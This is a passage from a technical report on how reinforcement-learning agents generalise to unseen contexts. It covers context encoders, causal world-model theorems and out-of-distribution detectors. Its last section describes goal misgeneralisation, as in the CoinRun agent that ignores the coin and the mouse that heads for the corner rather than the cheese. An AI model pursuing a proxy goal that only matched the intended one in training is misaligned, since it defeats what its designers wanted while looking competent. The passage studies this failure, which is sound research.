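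The experiments by Prasanna and colleagues fit this explanation in part. They rescaled each score so that 0 is the return of random actions and 1 that of a specialist. These are the walker's scores with state readings, outside the training range:

| What varied | Dreamer, context hidden | Context appended | cRSSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.806 |
| Motor strength | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
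| Both | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.677 |

Outside the training range, access to the true context helped when one property varied but hurt when both did. When both varied, cRSSM was the best of the three agents inside the range, at 0.982, and the worst outside it.

Prasanna and colleagues gave Dreamer images of a cart balancing a pole much longer or shorter than any in training, and had its decoder reconstruct them. With the context appended to the observation, the decoder drew the longest or shortest pole from the training range instead. They attribute this to the discrete codes in which Dreamer stores its state. The decoder in cRSSM receives the pole's length separately. For the short poles, it drew a somewhat blurred pole shorter than any in training, and for the long ones, it drew the longest training pole with some extra pixels at the top.

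With direct readings of the cart and pole, an agent trained on a single pole length scored 0.995 on the new lengths. With images, it scored 0.059, and even cRSSM scored only 0.374. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in interpreting unfamiliar images rather than in balancing the poles. An agent can fail in this way even if its control rule suits the new context perfectly.

### Unseen cars

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, tested context inference on cars in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. Their method, SPARC, is a variant of Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), the teacher-and-student method. RMA finishes training the teacher first, but SPARC trains both at once, so the student has to copy a context encoding that keeps changing. The student's policy drives the cars to collect the training data. Grooten and colleagues think training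 both at once helps because the student learns from many versions of the teacher and can't overfit to the flaws of one.

An isolation forest ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their specifications were. The agents trained on the more ordinary 80% and then drove the remaining 100 or so. The table shows the percentage of unseen cars that completed a lap.

| Agent | What it receives in the test | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
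|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-blind | current observation | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 |
| History as a plain input | recent history | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| RMA | recent history | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 |
| SPARC | recent history | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Informed agent | true specifications | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

On the training cars, the informed agent was the fastest of the five on every track and completed at least 99% of its laps. On unseen cars, it completed the fewest laps on two of the three tracks. cRSSM showed the same pattern on the walker, in a very different simulator. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the true context, because the informed agent received no history, which Grooten and colleagues believe can contain information about the situation that the specifications leave out.

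SPARC's advantage over the context-blind agent depended on the track. It was seven percentage points on the 25 km Nürburgring and three on Grand Valley. On the short rallycross track, both agents completed every lap, and the context-blind agent was slightly faster. A car may count as "unusual" because it combines ordinary values in an odd way, so these results mix new combinations with values outside the training range.

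A second experiment varied only the engine power and mass of one car, from 75% to 125% of normal in training and from 50% to 150% in testing. Outside the training range, SPARC completed 99.9% of laps, RMA 99.2% and the context-blind agent 98.8%. The contexts overlapped so much that good inference could add little. RMA failed mostly when the car was very light and had a powerful engine.

Wind produced larger differences between the agents. SPARC averaged a return of 10,018 on a simulated cheetah in wind outside the training range, compared with 7,821 for the informed agent and 5,725 for the context-blind one. The informed agent was clearly best on a hopper, while SPARC and the context-blind agent performed almost equally on a walker.

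A later update to the game changed the simulator's physics in ways that Grooten and colleagues didn't know. Without retraining, SPARC failed to finish with less than 5% of the unseen cars on Grand Valley, compared with about 10% for the informed agent. The informed agent's list of specifications had no entry for the new physics, while an encoder that works from history has at least some chance of picking up the effects of an unlisted property.

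### Gaps between training values are not the same as values beyond them

Some results that researchers describe as out-of-distribution are really about interpolation. Task-aware virtual training, the method of Kim and colleagues whose latent distances were described earlier, has a promising way to reach beyond the training range. It invents contexts by mixing the latent vectors of training contexts:

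z_virtual = α₁·z₁ + ... + α_M·z_M

The weights add up to 1, and some can be negative. If the latent vectors for c = 0.5 and c = 1.5 receive weights of -0.5 and 1.5, and distances in latent space match distances in c, the mixture represents c = 2. A decoder then generates rewards and next states for this virtual vehicle, and the policy trains on them. One loss requires the encoder to recover the mixture z from the generated data. Another network is trained to distinguish generated data from real data, which pushes the decoder towards realistic output.

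For changes in dynamics, however, one further step greatly reduces how far the method can reach beyond the training range. Errors in the generated next states made the agent overestimate its future returns, so Kim and colleagues blend each generated state with the real next state from a training context. The blend that worked best was only 10% generated state. For the vehicle at v = 1 with a push of -1, the correct predicted next velocity for c = 2 would be -1. If the real data come from c = 1, where the next velocity is 0, the blend is -0.1. The policy then trains on a vehicle labelled c = 2 that behaves like one with c = 1.1.

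The tests with changed dynamics don't show whether context inference works beyond the training range. In the two tasks with varying body mass, virtual training did very well, but the test multipliers, from 0.75 to 2.75, fell between those used in training, which were below 0.5 and from 3 to 3.5. Only the tests that changed the direction of movement or the position of a goal went beyond the training range. When a robot arm had to push an object to a goal outside the training region, virtual training succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 83% for Amago and 65% for VariBAD. When the arm only had to reach the goal, virtual training succeeded in 99% and Amago in 43%. These results are strong for new goals but provide little evidence about unfamiliar motors. The agent also collected a few exploratory episodes in each new task before the test.

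Nakhaei and colleagues train an encoder alongside a world model, and they tested it on contexts in gaps within the training range and on contexts beyond it. Performance hardly changed when target speeds lay between bands of training speeds. On a simulated finger that spins an object, the return was 943 for speeds inside the training bands and 948 for speeds between them. When a walker's torso length and target speed were both outside their training ranges, its return fell from 937 to 788.

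Two of the tasks, the ones most like an unseen motor, changed only the dynamics and used values outside the training range. For a hopper with new body masses, the method scored slightly higher outside the range than inside it (583 against 566). For a walker on surfaces with new friction, its score fell from 578 to 474. On the walker task, the method led the next best by 56 points inside the range but was 11 points behind outside it, so the advantage of better inference disappeared.

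### Readings that leave the range

An encoder can also fail in a familiar context if the readings it receives are unfamiliar. In Mesbah and Wu's grid-world experiments, models that received global coordinates made worse predictions in new rooms. Those rooms differed from the training room in both position and layout, so one further test moved the training room 26 or 39 cells to the side without changing its walls or the rules of movement. Predictions from global coordinates still got worse the farther the room was moved, while predictions from distances to obstacles were much more stable. Models that received both kinds of reading performed between the two.

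In another test, the obstacles moved but the room stayed in place. Errors rose around the obstacles' new positions, which is unsurprising because coordinates alone don't show where an obstacle is.

Mesbah and Wu also examined the latent vectors inside TD-MPC, one of the two agents they used. They fitted a linear readout that recovered the agent's direction from these vectors in the training room, then applied it unchanged elsewhere. The readout sometimes failed, most badly when the agent relied on coordinates and the room had moved, so the model's representation of direction depended on location.

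These experiments measured prediction errors and had no context encoder, so they don't show how much return an agent would lose. They do suggest that an encoder could fail on inputs outside its training range. Suppose one encoder for the vehicle receives the velocities before and after a push, another receives only their difference, and both are trained at velocities between -1 and 1. At a velocity of 20, an ordinary motor with c = 1 still changes the velocity by -1 after a push of -1, so the second encoder receives a familiar input. The first receives 20 and 19, and could return almost anything. Giving the encoder the difference avoids this failure without more data, but the designer needs some knowledge of which differences matter.

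### How little the guarantees rule out

Without tests in every context, a bound on the harm from a poor estimate would be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the value-error bound of Nakhaei and colleagues allows a loss of 9,900 × 0.01 = 99 for a transition error of 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, so even this small error could mean losing 99% of the value that the model predicts.

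Part of this is slack in the bound, but part is a real danger. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterwards, and its model leaves out a 0.5% chance of falling at each step. This counts as a transition error of 0.01, because the model assigns 0.005 too much probability to staying upright and 0.005 too little to falling. The model predicts a value of 100, but the true value is about 67. That gap of about 33 is the largest that a transition error of this size can cause, so the bound overstates the worst case by a factor of three.

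The bound also covers only the difference between one policy's predicted and actual value, while a designer would want to know the regret. If the agent chooses the policy with the highest value in its model, the standard argument gives a regret bound twice as large, 198, even though regret can't exceed 100.

For the vehicle, the requirement is far stricter than what driving needs. To keep the transition error at 0.01 for pushes of size 1, the encoder must estimate c to within about 0.00125, which would take about 6,400 unit pushes by the least-squares formula. When c = 2 and the estimate is 1.5, the transition error is close to its maximum of 2 and the bound rises to nearly 20,000, yet the driver stops the vehicle in three steps. The driver only needs an estimate that leads to a suitable push, and choosing one is much easier than predicting the exact distribution of the next velocity.

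Nakhaei and colleagues also measured the three sources of error in the bound separately. In most of their experiments, inferring the task from past transitions contributed more error than compressing the state or modelling the dynamics. This supports efforts to improve encoders, but the measurements were taken as the models trained and don't show how the errors grow in new contexts.

### Tests that would settle the matter

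Return alone can't show why an agent fails outside the range. The encoder may have returned a bad estimate, the policy may have misused a good one, or the task may have become impossible. Researchers could separate these causes by freezing a trained agent and changing only the estimate that its policy receives in each new context:

| Estimate given to the policy | What a high return would indicate |
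|---|---|
| The encoder's own output | inference and control both work |
| The teacher's encoding of the true context | the policy can use a correct encoding |
| The encoder's output, limited to the training range | the policy does better with familiar values |
| An estimate from a different context | the policy hardly depends on the estimate |

SPARC would suit this test because its training already produces a teacher with access to the true context. The informed agent in the racing experiments is not a substitute for that teacher because it is a separate network that takes raw specifications as input. For a fair comparison, the policy given the true context would also need the same history as SPARC. Specialists trained in the new contexts, like those Prasanna and colleagues used to scale their scores, would show how much return was achievable.

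The encoder should be tested separately. An experimenter could apply the same pushes to vehicles with c = 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and so on up to 4, and record where the estimate stops following the true value. Using identical pushes matters because a change in driving could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the encoder. If the encoder outputs a latent vector, a linear readout fitted on the training contexts would provide the estimate. The experimenter should use separate runs for values in gaps in the training range, values beyond it and new combinations, and report each set of results separately.

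The Actuator Inversion Benchmark doesn't test what would be the hardest case, a reversed motor after training only on normal ones. If c = -1, an encoder that has learned to divide the change in velocity by the push would return about -1 after a single push. An encoder that has only learned to tell weak motors from strong ones would probably return 0.5, and the driver would push harder in the wrong direction.

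## Is causal knowledge necessary for robustness?

To recognise a reversed motor after being trained only on normal ones, an encoder must have learned how a push changes the velocity. This suggests that coping with unseen contexts requires causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, showing that any agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. However, the proof relies on conditions that most agents in this field don't meet.

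### What the theorem states

The causal model in the theorem is a causal Bayesian network. It consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to their direct effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Correlations are enough to predict what an observer will see, but a causal model can also be used to predict the effects of intervening on a variable.

Richens and Everitt treat a change of environment as such an interference, or shift, written σ. They allow "local interventions", which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. They also allow mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 - q. For each shift the agent returns a policy π_σ, and its expected utility must come within δ of the best possible:

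E[U | π_σ, σ] ≥ E[U | π\*_σ, σ] - δ

If this holds for every mixture of local interventions, the policies alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. When δ = 0, the reconstruction is exact and covers every variable that influences the utility.

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are environments with finely balanced parameters, such as one where a cause changes only the spread of a quantity and the utility depends only on its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with small regret. Neither proof depends on the agent's internal workings or how it learned.

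### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

The proof works by varying the shift and finding where the agent's choice changes. Suppose a mechanic must guess each morning whether a vehicle's motor is weak or normal, scoring 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The motor is weak with probability 0.8 after a night in the frost and 0.3 after a night in a garage. The mechanic can't inspect the vehicle, but an experimenter announces what she has arranged. The experimenter knows the scoring rule and wants to find the two probabilities.

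1. She announces that the vehicle stood in the frost. A good mechanic guesses "weak".
2. She announces that she has fitted a motor known to be normal. The mechanic guesses "normal".
3. She announces a lottery, with frost at probability q and the normal motor at probability 1 - q. Guessing "weak" now earns 0.8q on average and guessing "normal" earns 1 - 0.8q. The two are equal at q = 0.625.
4. She tries many values of q, sees the guess flip at 0.625, and calculates 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

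She repeats the procedure for the garage, this time mixing it with a motor known to be weak. The flip comes at about 0.714, which gives a 0.3 probability that the motor is weak. This differs from the 0.8 under frost, so the graph needs an arrow from frost to motor. If she then leaves the parking to chance and finds from the flip that 40% of motors are weak overall, frost must occur on one night in five, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the utility to its causes and then to their causes.

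The experimenter learns less from an imperfect mechanic. If he may lose up to 0.05 of his expected score, his guess in the frost lottery can flip anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, so her estimate can fall between 0.76 and 0.84. If frost raised the probability of a weak motor only from 0.30 to 0.33, she might miss the arrow.

### The agent already knows what has changed

The mechanic in this example hears every announcement. Likewise, the theorem assumes that the agent's policy receives σ as an input, and Richens and Everitt compare σ to the context variable in zero-shot reinforcement learning. In this report's terms, the agent is a context-conditioned policy with access to the true context. The theorem therefore assumes that the context is already recognised and concerns what the agent must know to use it.

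Richens and Everitt defend this by pointing out that known shifts are easier to handle than unknown ones. An agent that copes without the announcements could also cope with them by ignoring them, so it must have the same causal knowledge. The logic is sound, but no such agent exists in the mechanic's case. Without announcements, he has to make the same guess whether the experimenter has fitted a weak motor or a normal one, so he will be wrong in one case. To do better, he would need evidence of what she did, and the theorem doesn't cover how he would interpret it.

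A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, makes a related objection. Real agents learn about changes through senses that are part of the world, whereas this agent in effect senses them from outside it. The post also calls the term "world model" misleading. The experimenter could recover the figure of 0.8 even if the mechanic were reading his guesses from a huge table of memorised answers. The theorem shows that the policies contain the information, but not that the agent uses a causal model when it decides.

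The second major assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. A guess doesn't change the motor, but a push changes its velocity, so the original theorem excludes most of reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes it and applies the result to partially observable problems. The method for extracting the causal model still relies on having the best policy for each shift, so the agent doesn't have to recognise the shift.

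The theorem also requires robustness to shifts in every variable of the environment, and it requires the best policy to depend on the environment. A driver who only encounters motors with c between 0.5 and 1.5 can use a = -v, and nobody could work out c from that rule. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, though less of it. When contexts overlap, the amount may be very small.

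### New goals and new environments

In a sequel, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know to pursue many goals in one environment. The agent can see the full state, and the environment's rules don't change. A goal may consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and for every such goal the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 - δ times the best possible. The agent's choices then determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

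√(2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.03 when n = 501. The proof again uses forced choices. For example, one could offer an agent a choice between two goals, one requiring an action to work more than 30 times in 50 attempts and the other requiring it to work 30 times or fewer. The agent's first move towards one of the goals would indicate which it was more likely to achieve.

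The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all such goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided that the agents performed well on average on long goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state, and to less general agents.

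A transition model isn't necessarily a causal model of everything in the state. Suppose a motor's temperature and strength always change together between one reading and the next. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each pair of values is after each action. But if someone cools the motor from outside, the agent also needs to know whether the temperature affects the strength or the other way round. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

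### When nobody announces the change

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, come closer to the problem of hidden contexts. Their agent is not told which environment, or "domain", it is in and must rely on its memory of what has happened so far. Suppose a good agent reaches the same state in two domains but needs to act differently there in each. An agent that performs nearly optimally in both domains must then have different memory contents when it reaches that state in one than in the other.

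They also calculate by how much. Let ρ be the probability that a good policy reaches the shared state, t the time it takes, ε_gap the value lost there by choosing a wrong action, and ε the agent's allowed loss. If t is the same in both domains, the total variation distance between the two distributions of memory contents is at least

1 - 2ε / (ρ · γ^t · ε_gap)

With ρ = 1, γ^t = 0.9, ε_gap = 1 and ε = 0.09, the distance is at least 0.8. If the two domains were equally common, an observer who saw only the memory could then name the domain correctly at least 90% of the time.

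The result can also show that a task is impossible. Suppose a vehicle starts at v = 1 and its motor may be normal or reversed. The driver's memory is empty when the first push is due, so it is the same in both cases. No driver can therefore be nearly optimal in both, compared with one who knows which motor the vehicle has. The theorem specifies what memory must contain by a certain moment, but not how the agent can get that information in time.

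But the agent's memory doesn't have to distinguish every domain. Yamin and colleagues call two domains "control-equivalent" if the same actions are nearly optimal in both, for every relevant goal and state. The agent also doesn't need to distinguish non-equivalent domains if some action is good enough in both. This case is the theoretical counterpart of overlapping contexts. To recover the dynamics from memory, they must also assume that the memory is good enough to predict the value of many extra goals that test what happens after one step.

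*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could use causal knowledge. It represents shifts as interventions on a causal model, and the agent maintains a joint belief about the current state and the domain. Recognising the domain is therefore part of planning, but the agent starts with a causal model instead of having to learn one.

### Can varied training do the job by itself?

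None of these theorems requires a special architecture. Richens and Everitt use theirs to argue that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn causal structure, whatever its design. They cite a language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training distribution.

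The best direct evidence for relying on variety comes from Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. They trained 1,240 world models on recordings of two to four simulated agents that had to coordinate, for example to pass each other in a narrow space. A number between 0 and 1, which they call interventional strength, set how often the agents acted at random instead of following an expert policy. Some models received a mask that discouraged them from using variables an estimated causal graph didn't connect, while others received no graph.

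Having agents act more randomly during training improved both the estimated causal graphs and the models' predictions once the agents followed new policies. Models with better graphs therefore predicted better, but this correlation disappeared among models trained with the same amount of randomness. When the models could observe everything, those without a graph predicted as well as those with one. Models given a deliberately corrupted graph predicted worse than models with no graph.

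The earlier example of expert drivers helps to explain this result. In their records, the size of the push seemed not to matter because every vehicle stopped. If the drivers sometimes pushed at random, the records would also contain vehicles with c = 1 that received a push of -2 and ended at -1. An ordinary model could learn from these records that the push matters, without anyone drawing a graph.

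The graph did help when the models had only a partial view and had to predict in a stretched version of a room. Models with the graph then had 16% lower error than models without it on new positions, and 51% lower error on familiar ones. This exception is important for hidden contexts, which are also a form of partial observation. The experiments mostly changed the agents' behaviour, not the physics, and they measured prediction errors instead of returns.

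Ordinary training methods may also favour causal factors more than their designers intended. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) studied an agent that must fetch a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. In training the agent always starts near the key, so being near the door is a reliable sign that it has the key. An agent that relies on this sign will try to open the door without the key if it starts near the door.

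Many algorithms train on the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the situation. Suau shows that, if Φ is the agent's summary of its situation, the advantage equals

(1 - P(s, a | Φ)) · (value of this case - average value of the other cases with the same Φ)

If 95% of the agent's experience near the door involves the key and the same action, the first factor is only 0.05 for that case, but 0.95 for a case that makes up the other 5%, such as arriving without the key. Rare cases that contradict the habit therefore affect learning more. In three simple environments, agents trained on advantages coped with unusual starting positions, but agents trained on plain action values did not. However, if an agent never reached the door without the key, the weighting would have no such experience to amplify.

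The same limit applies to variety in general. As Richens and Everitt acknowledge, an agent can't learn a causal model from reward if its training data don't determine that model. If all the heavy vehicles in training are red and none of the light ones are, the agent can't separate the effects of mass from those of colour, however many more such vehicles it sees. Painting the vehicles at random would separate them, and domain randomisation does the equivalent for every property the designer thinks of varying.

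Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that more data, memory and computation won't be enough, and that an agent should represent its environment's mechanisms explicitly. They distinguish what can be learned by seeing, by doing, and by imagining what would have happened otherwise. Their argument is strong for agents that learn from other drivers' records, but weaker for agents that can try actions themselves, because those agents' own experience already shows the effects of their actions. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) concludes that an agent can recover the local causal structure from its own transitions, provided there are no unobserved confounders. A hidden context can break that condition if the agent's actions come to depend on it.

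### Causes that can't be separated, and when that matters

Some causal questions can't be answered from driving data, however varied the driving. A vehicle's motion depends on its strength and mass only through their ratio, so a vehicle with strength 1 and mass 1 moves the same way as one with strength 2 and mass 2. In Yamin and colleagues' terms, the two are control-equivalent for any goal that concerns only motion.

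This changes if someone adds a load of mass 1 and tells the driver about it. The first vehicle now has c = 1/2 and the second has c = 2/3, so from v = 1 the best pushes are -2 and -1.5. A driver who always chooses correctly after such announcements must know the strength and mass separately, as Richens and Everitt's theorem would suggest. A driver who doesn't know them might push the second vehicle by -2, which takes v to about -0.33. The driver can then work out the new c from the result and stop the vehicle with the next push. Feedback can therefore replace some causal knowledge, but only after one inaccurate push.

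Intervening with a known load also solves the identification problem, which no amount of ordinary driving could do. If c is the response before loading and c' the response afterwards, the original mass is c'/(c - c'), which gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first vehicle and 0.667/0.333 = 2 for the second.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie et al., 2025) proves that an observer can recover the complete causal graph of the hidden factors behind its observations without knowing what changed between environments. The observer can also recover the factors themselves, up to limited ambiguities. In the paper's setting, the hidden factors Z influence one another and produce the observations X = g(Z), where g is unknown. The relations between the factors vary from one environment to the next, and several may change at once.

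The proof has several requirements:

- The function g must be smooth and invertible, so that different factors never produce the same observation.
- The noise in each factor must follow certain forms, such as Gaussian noise added to the effect of its causes.
- The environments must differ in enough independent ways. For two factors, one of which influences the other, the conditions require at least eight environments.

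Each of these environments is a distribution of cases, so the last condition requires eight depots with different mixes of vehicles, not just eight vehicles. The first condition fails for a driver who observes only motion, because (1, 1) and (2, 2) look the same. Adding a weighbridge would satisfy the first condition, because the driver could then calculate strength as c times the measured mass.

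Some ambiguity would remain even then. Suppose depots tend to fit stronger motors to heavier vehicles, so that mass influences strength. The method would recover the arrow from mass to strength, and mass up to a change of scale, but its estimate of strength might still be a mixture of strength and mass. The theory assumes unlimited data, and Ng and colleagues checked it in simulations. It does show that an observer need not know which factor changed, which is encouraging for robots whose environments change in unplanned ways.

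### Comparing like with like

Many published comparisons can't show whether causal structure helps, because the causal method also receives extra knowledge. In the survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, an algorithm called CausalPPO removes at least 99.8% of the performance gap caused by misleading features. It ignores those features "by construction", so the result shows the benefit of already knowing which features to ignore, but doesn't show the benefit of being able to identify them.

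Speed of relearning is also a separate question from robustness. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh et al., 2020) showed that, for a simple cause-effect pair, a model with the correct causal direction adapts much faster when the change affects the cause. An agent with frozen weights can't benefit from this faster adaptation.

Where the data do match, the evidence is mixed. AdaRL's masks and CATAL's separated factors raised scores, but the graphs of Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell didn't help under full observation. The recurrent agent Amago handled reversed motors well without any causal design, though it had trained on both motor directions.

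A more decisive experiment would vary the training data and the causal structure separately. For the vehicle, one training set could contain many independent combinations of strength and mass, while another of the same size could contain only a few. Both would include a motor label and a weight reading, because motion alone can't separate strength from mass. Researchers would train the same agent on each set with no mask, a learned mask, the correct mask and a deliberately wrong one. They would test each version on combinations missing from both sets.

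| Result on the missing combinations | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The agent without a mask catches up as variety increases | varied training is enough |
| The correct mask keeps a clear lead even with varied data | causal structure adds something that variety doesn't |
| The correct mask helps but the learned one doesn't | the difficulty lies in discovering the structure |
| The wrong mask helps as much as the correct one | the benefit comes from using fewer connections, not from causality |

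The score should include the first push, because an ordinary encoder can estimate c from the motion after one or two pushes. After that, the average return may no longer show any advantage from knowing the causes in advance.

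## Does recognition come in time, and does the agent act on it?

If an agent follows the rule a = -v and its motor is reversed, the vehicle's speed doubles at every step. An agent that recognises the reversal after one push can still stop easily, but after 20 pushes the vehicle is moving about a million times faster than at the start. The agent must also act on what it recognises, and some agents have carried on as before even when the evidence was clear.

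### Good detectors with late alarms

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew built *OOD-RL-Bench* to compare detectors on equal terms. They tested it on LunarLander, a simulated task in which an agent lands a small spacecraft by firing its main engine, a side engine or no engine at each step. They used one trained policy that landed reliably, and fitted eight detectors to 30 of its normal flights. Test flights lasted up to 500 steps, and a disturbance began at step 166, so the detectors had at most 334 steps to raise an alarm.

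Five of the nine kinds of disturbance altered only the recorded sensor readings, for example by adding noise or delaying them. The other four acted during the flight. In one, the engine command sometimes stuck. Another multiplied every movement of the lander by a constant, a third introduced this scaling gradually, and the fourth applied it only on steps when the policy selected the main engine.

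The main measure was again AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mittag and colleagues compared each abnormal step with the same step of a normal flight. A detector that measures how fast nearby trajectories diverge averaged only 0.54 in this comparison, but 0.90 when abnormal steps were compared with earlier steps of the same flight. The detector's score tended to rise during any flight, so it was partly measuring elapsed time.

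| What the detector measures | Average AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.874 | 272 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 49 |
| Low density under normal data | 0.730 | 163 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.720 | 132 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 130 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 109 |
| Divergence of nearby trajectories | 0.539 | 262 |
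| Running total of deviations (CUSUM) | 0.495 | 146 |

PEDM was the best at separating abnormal steps from normal ones, but it also had the longest average delay, at 272 steps. A flight without any alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, so this average combines late alarms with missed ones.

The delay comes mostly from a strict threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set to PEDM's highest score on normal data held out from training. A step therefore raises an alarm only if it scores higher than every step in that data. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, since it only measures how often abnormal steps score higher than normal ones.

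In the vehicle example, a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise an alarm late. Suppose the driver's model assumes c = 1.5, the strongest motor in training, but the motor has c = 1.66. With pushes of size 1, the errors shift by 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. An error from this vehicle, measured in the direction of the push, is larger than one from a c = 1.5 vehicle about 87% of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.87, close to PEDM's average. If the alarm threshold is the largest of 1,000 normal errors, and that error was 3.2 standard deviations, the driver will wait about 18 pushes for an alarm. If a bump in the road once gave a normal vehicle an error of 5 standard deviations, the wait grows to about 3,000 pushes, while the AUROC stays at 0.87. Averaging the errors would reveal the change much sooner, since the average would reach three standard errors after four pushes.

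A lower threshold would trigger alarms earlier but also cause more false alarms. To detect 95% of the abnormal steps when all movements were scaled, PEDM would also have to flag 17% of normal steps, or about 57 of the last 334 steps in a normal flight. For gradual scaling, it would have to flag 49% of normal steps.

The four disturbances that acted during the flight are the closest to an unseen context:

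| Disturbance | Best AUROC | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay of any detector | AUROC of the fastest detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine command sticks | 0.919 | 45 | 32 | 0.889 |
| All movements scaled | 0.927 | 297 | 27 | 0.899 |
| Scaling grows gradually | 0.869 | 326 | 81 | 0.799 |
| Scaling only with the main engine | 0.636 | 334 | 146 | 0.470 |

When all movements were scaled, the detector based on recent readings was almost as accurate as PEDM and raised the alarm 270 steps earlier, so it would be the obvious choice there. In the last row, the fastest detector did slightly worse than guessing, so its alarms contained no information about the fault even though they came after it.

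The score of 0.636 is low partly because the benchmark labels every step after the onset as abnormal, although steps without the main engine still follow the old physics. If the main engine fired on 27% of steps, a detector that caught all of those and guessed on the rest would score 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64. But PEDM's delay of 334 means it practically never raised an alarm, so it was not such a detector.

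An alarm also doesn't identify the fault. The best detector for the stuck engine measured only how unusual the lander's state was. It did well because a stuck engine soon takes the lander to places it doesn't normally go.

### Do alarms track lost return?

How much delay is acceptable depends on how quickly a new context does damage. Suppose the vehicle has a separate brake that works only at speeds below 10, and the driver starts at v = 1 with the rule a = -v. Without noise, the brake remains usable for this long:

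| Motor | Steps until the brake is no longer usable |
|---|---|
| c = 4 | 2 |
| c = -1 | 3 |
| c = 2.1 | 24 |
| c = 1.66 | no limit |

An alarm after 272 steps would be too late for all three motors that need one. The fourth motor is also new, but the vehicle settles without help, so an alarm would only interrupt the drive.

Detectors that learn from normal experience can't make this distinction, because they measure how unusual an experience is, not how much it will reduce the return. In the earlier experiments, the harmless back of a door set off an alarm, while the socks that slowed the racing car barely changed its average prediction error.

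Large changes are easier to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.93 when they were 120% larger. If return falls gradually as the change grows, the small changes that a detector misses reduce return only slightly. But a policy may instead work well up to some size of change and then fail abruptly, in which case a detector is useful only if it becomes reliable before that point.

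*OOD-RL-Bench* doesn't show where that point lies. For five of the nine disturbances, Mittag and colleagues altered the recording after the flight. The policy never received the false readings, so they couldn't affect its return. The policy did react to the other four, and the recordings contain its rewards, but the published comparison covers only detection. The detectors also scored each flight after it had ended, so no alarm could trigger a fallback.

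### The right physics and the wrong goal

Some failures occur without any change in the dynamics, so a detector based on prediction errors misses them. In a well-known example from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

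In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A detector that checks images might flag a coin in an unusual place, but it might just as easily flag new scenery.

The same thing could happen to a driver who knows c perfectly. Suppose the task is to match the speed of the vehicle ahead, which was always parked in training. A driver who learned to stop gets the same reward in training as one who learned to match speeds. In traffic moving at speed 1, the driver who learned to stop correctly estimates c and predicts every reading, but still stops in the middle of the road.

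*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case where a mouse searches mazes for cheese. In all but a few of the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse with the proxy goal "go to the corner" would therefore mostly behave the same way as one with the goal "go to the cheese".

Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best average return, it may produce this mouse. In mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, the same mouse could lose almost all of the return.

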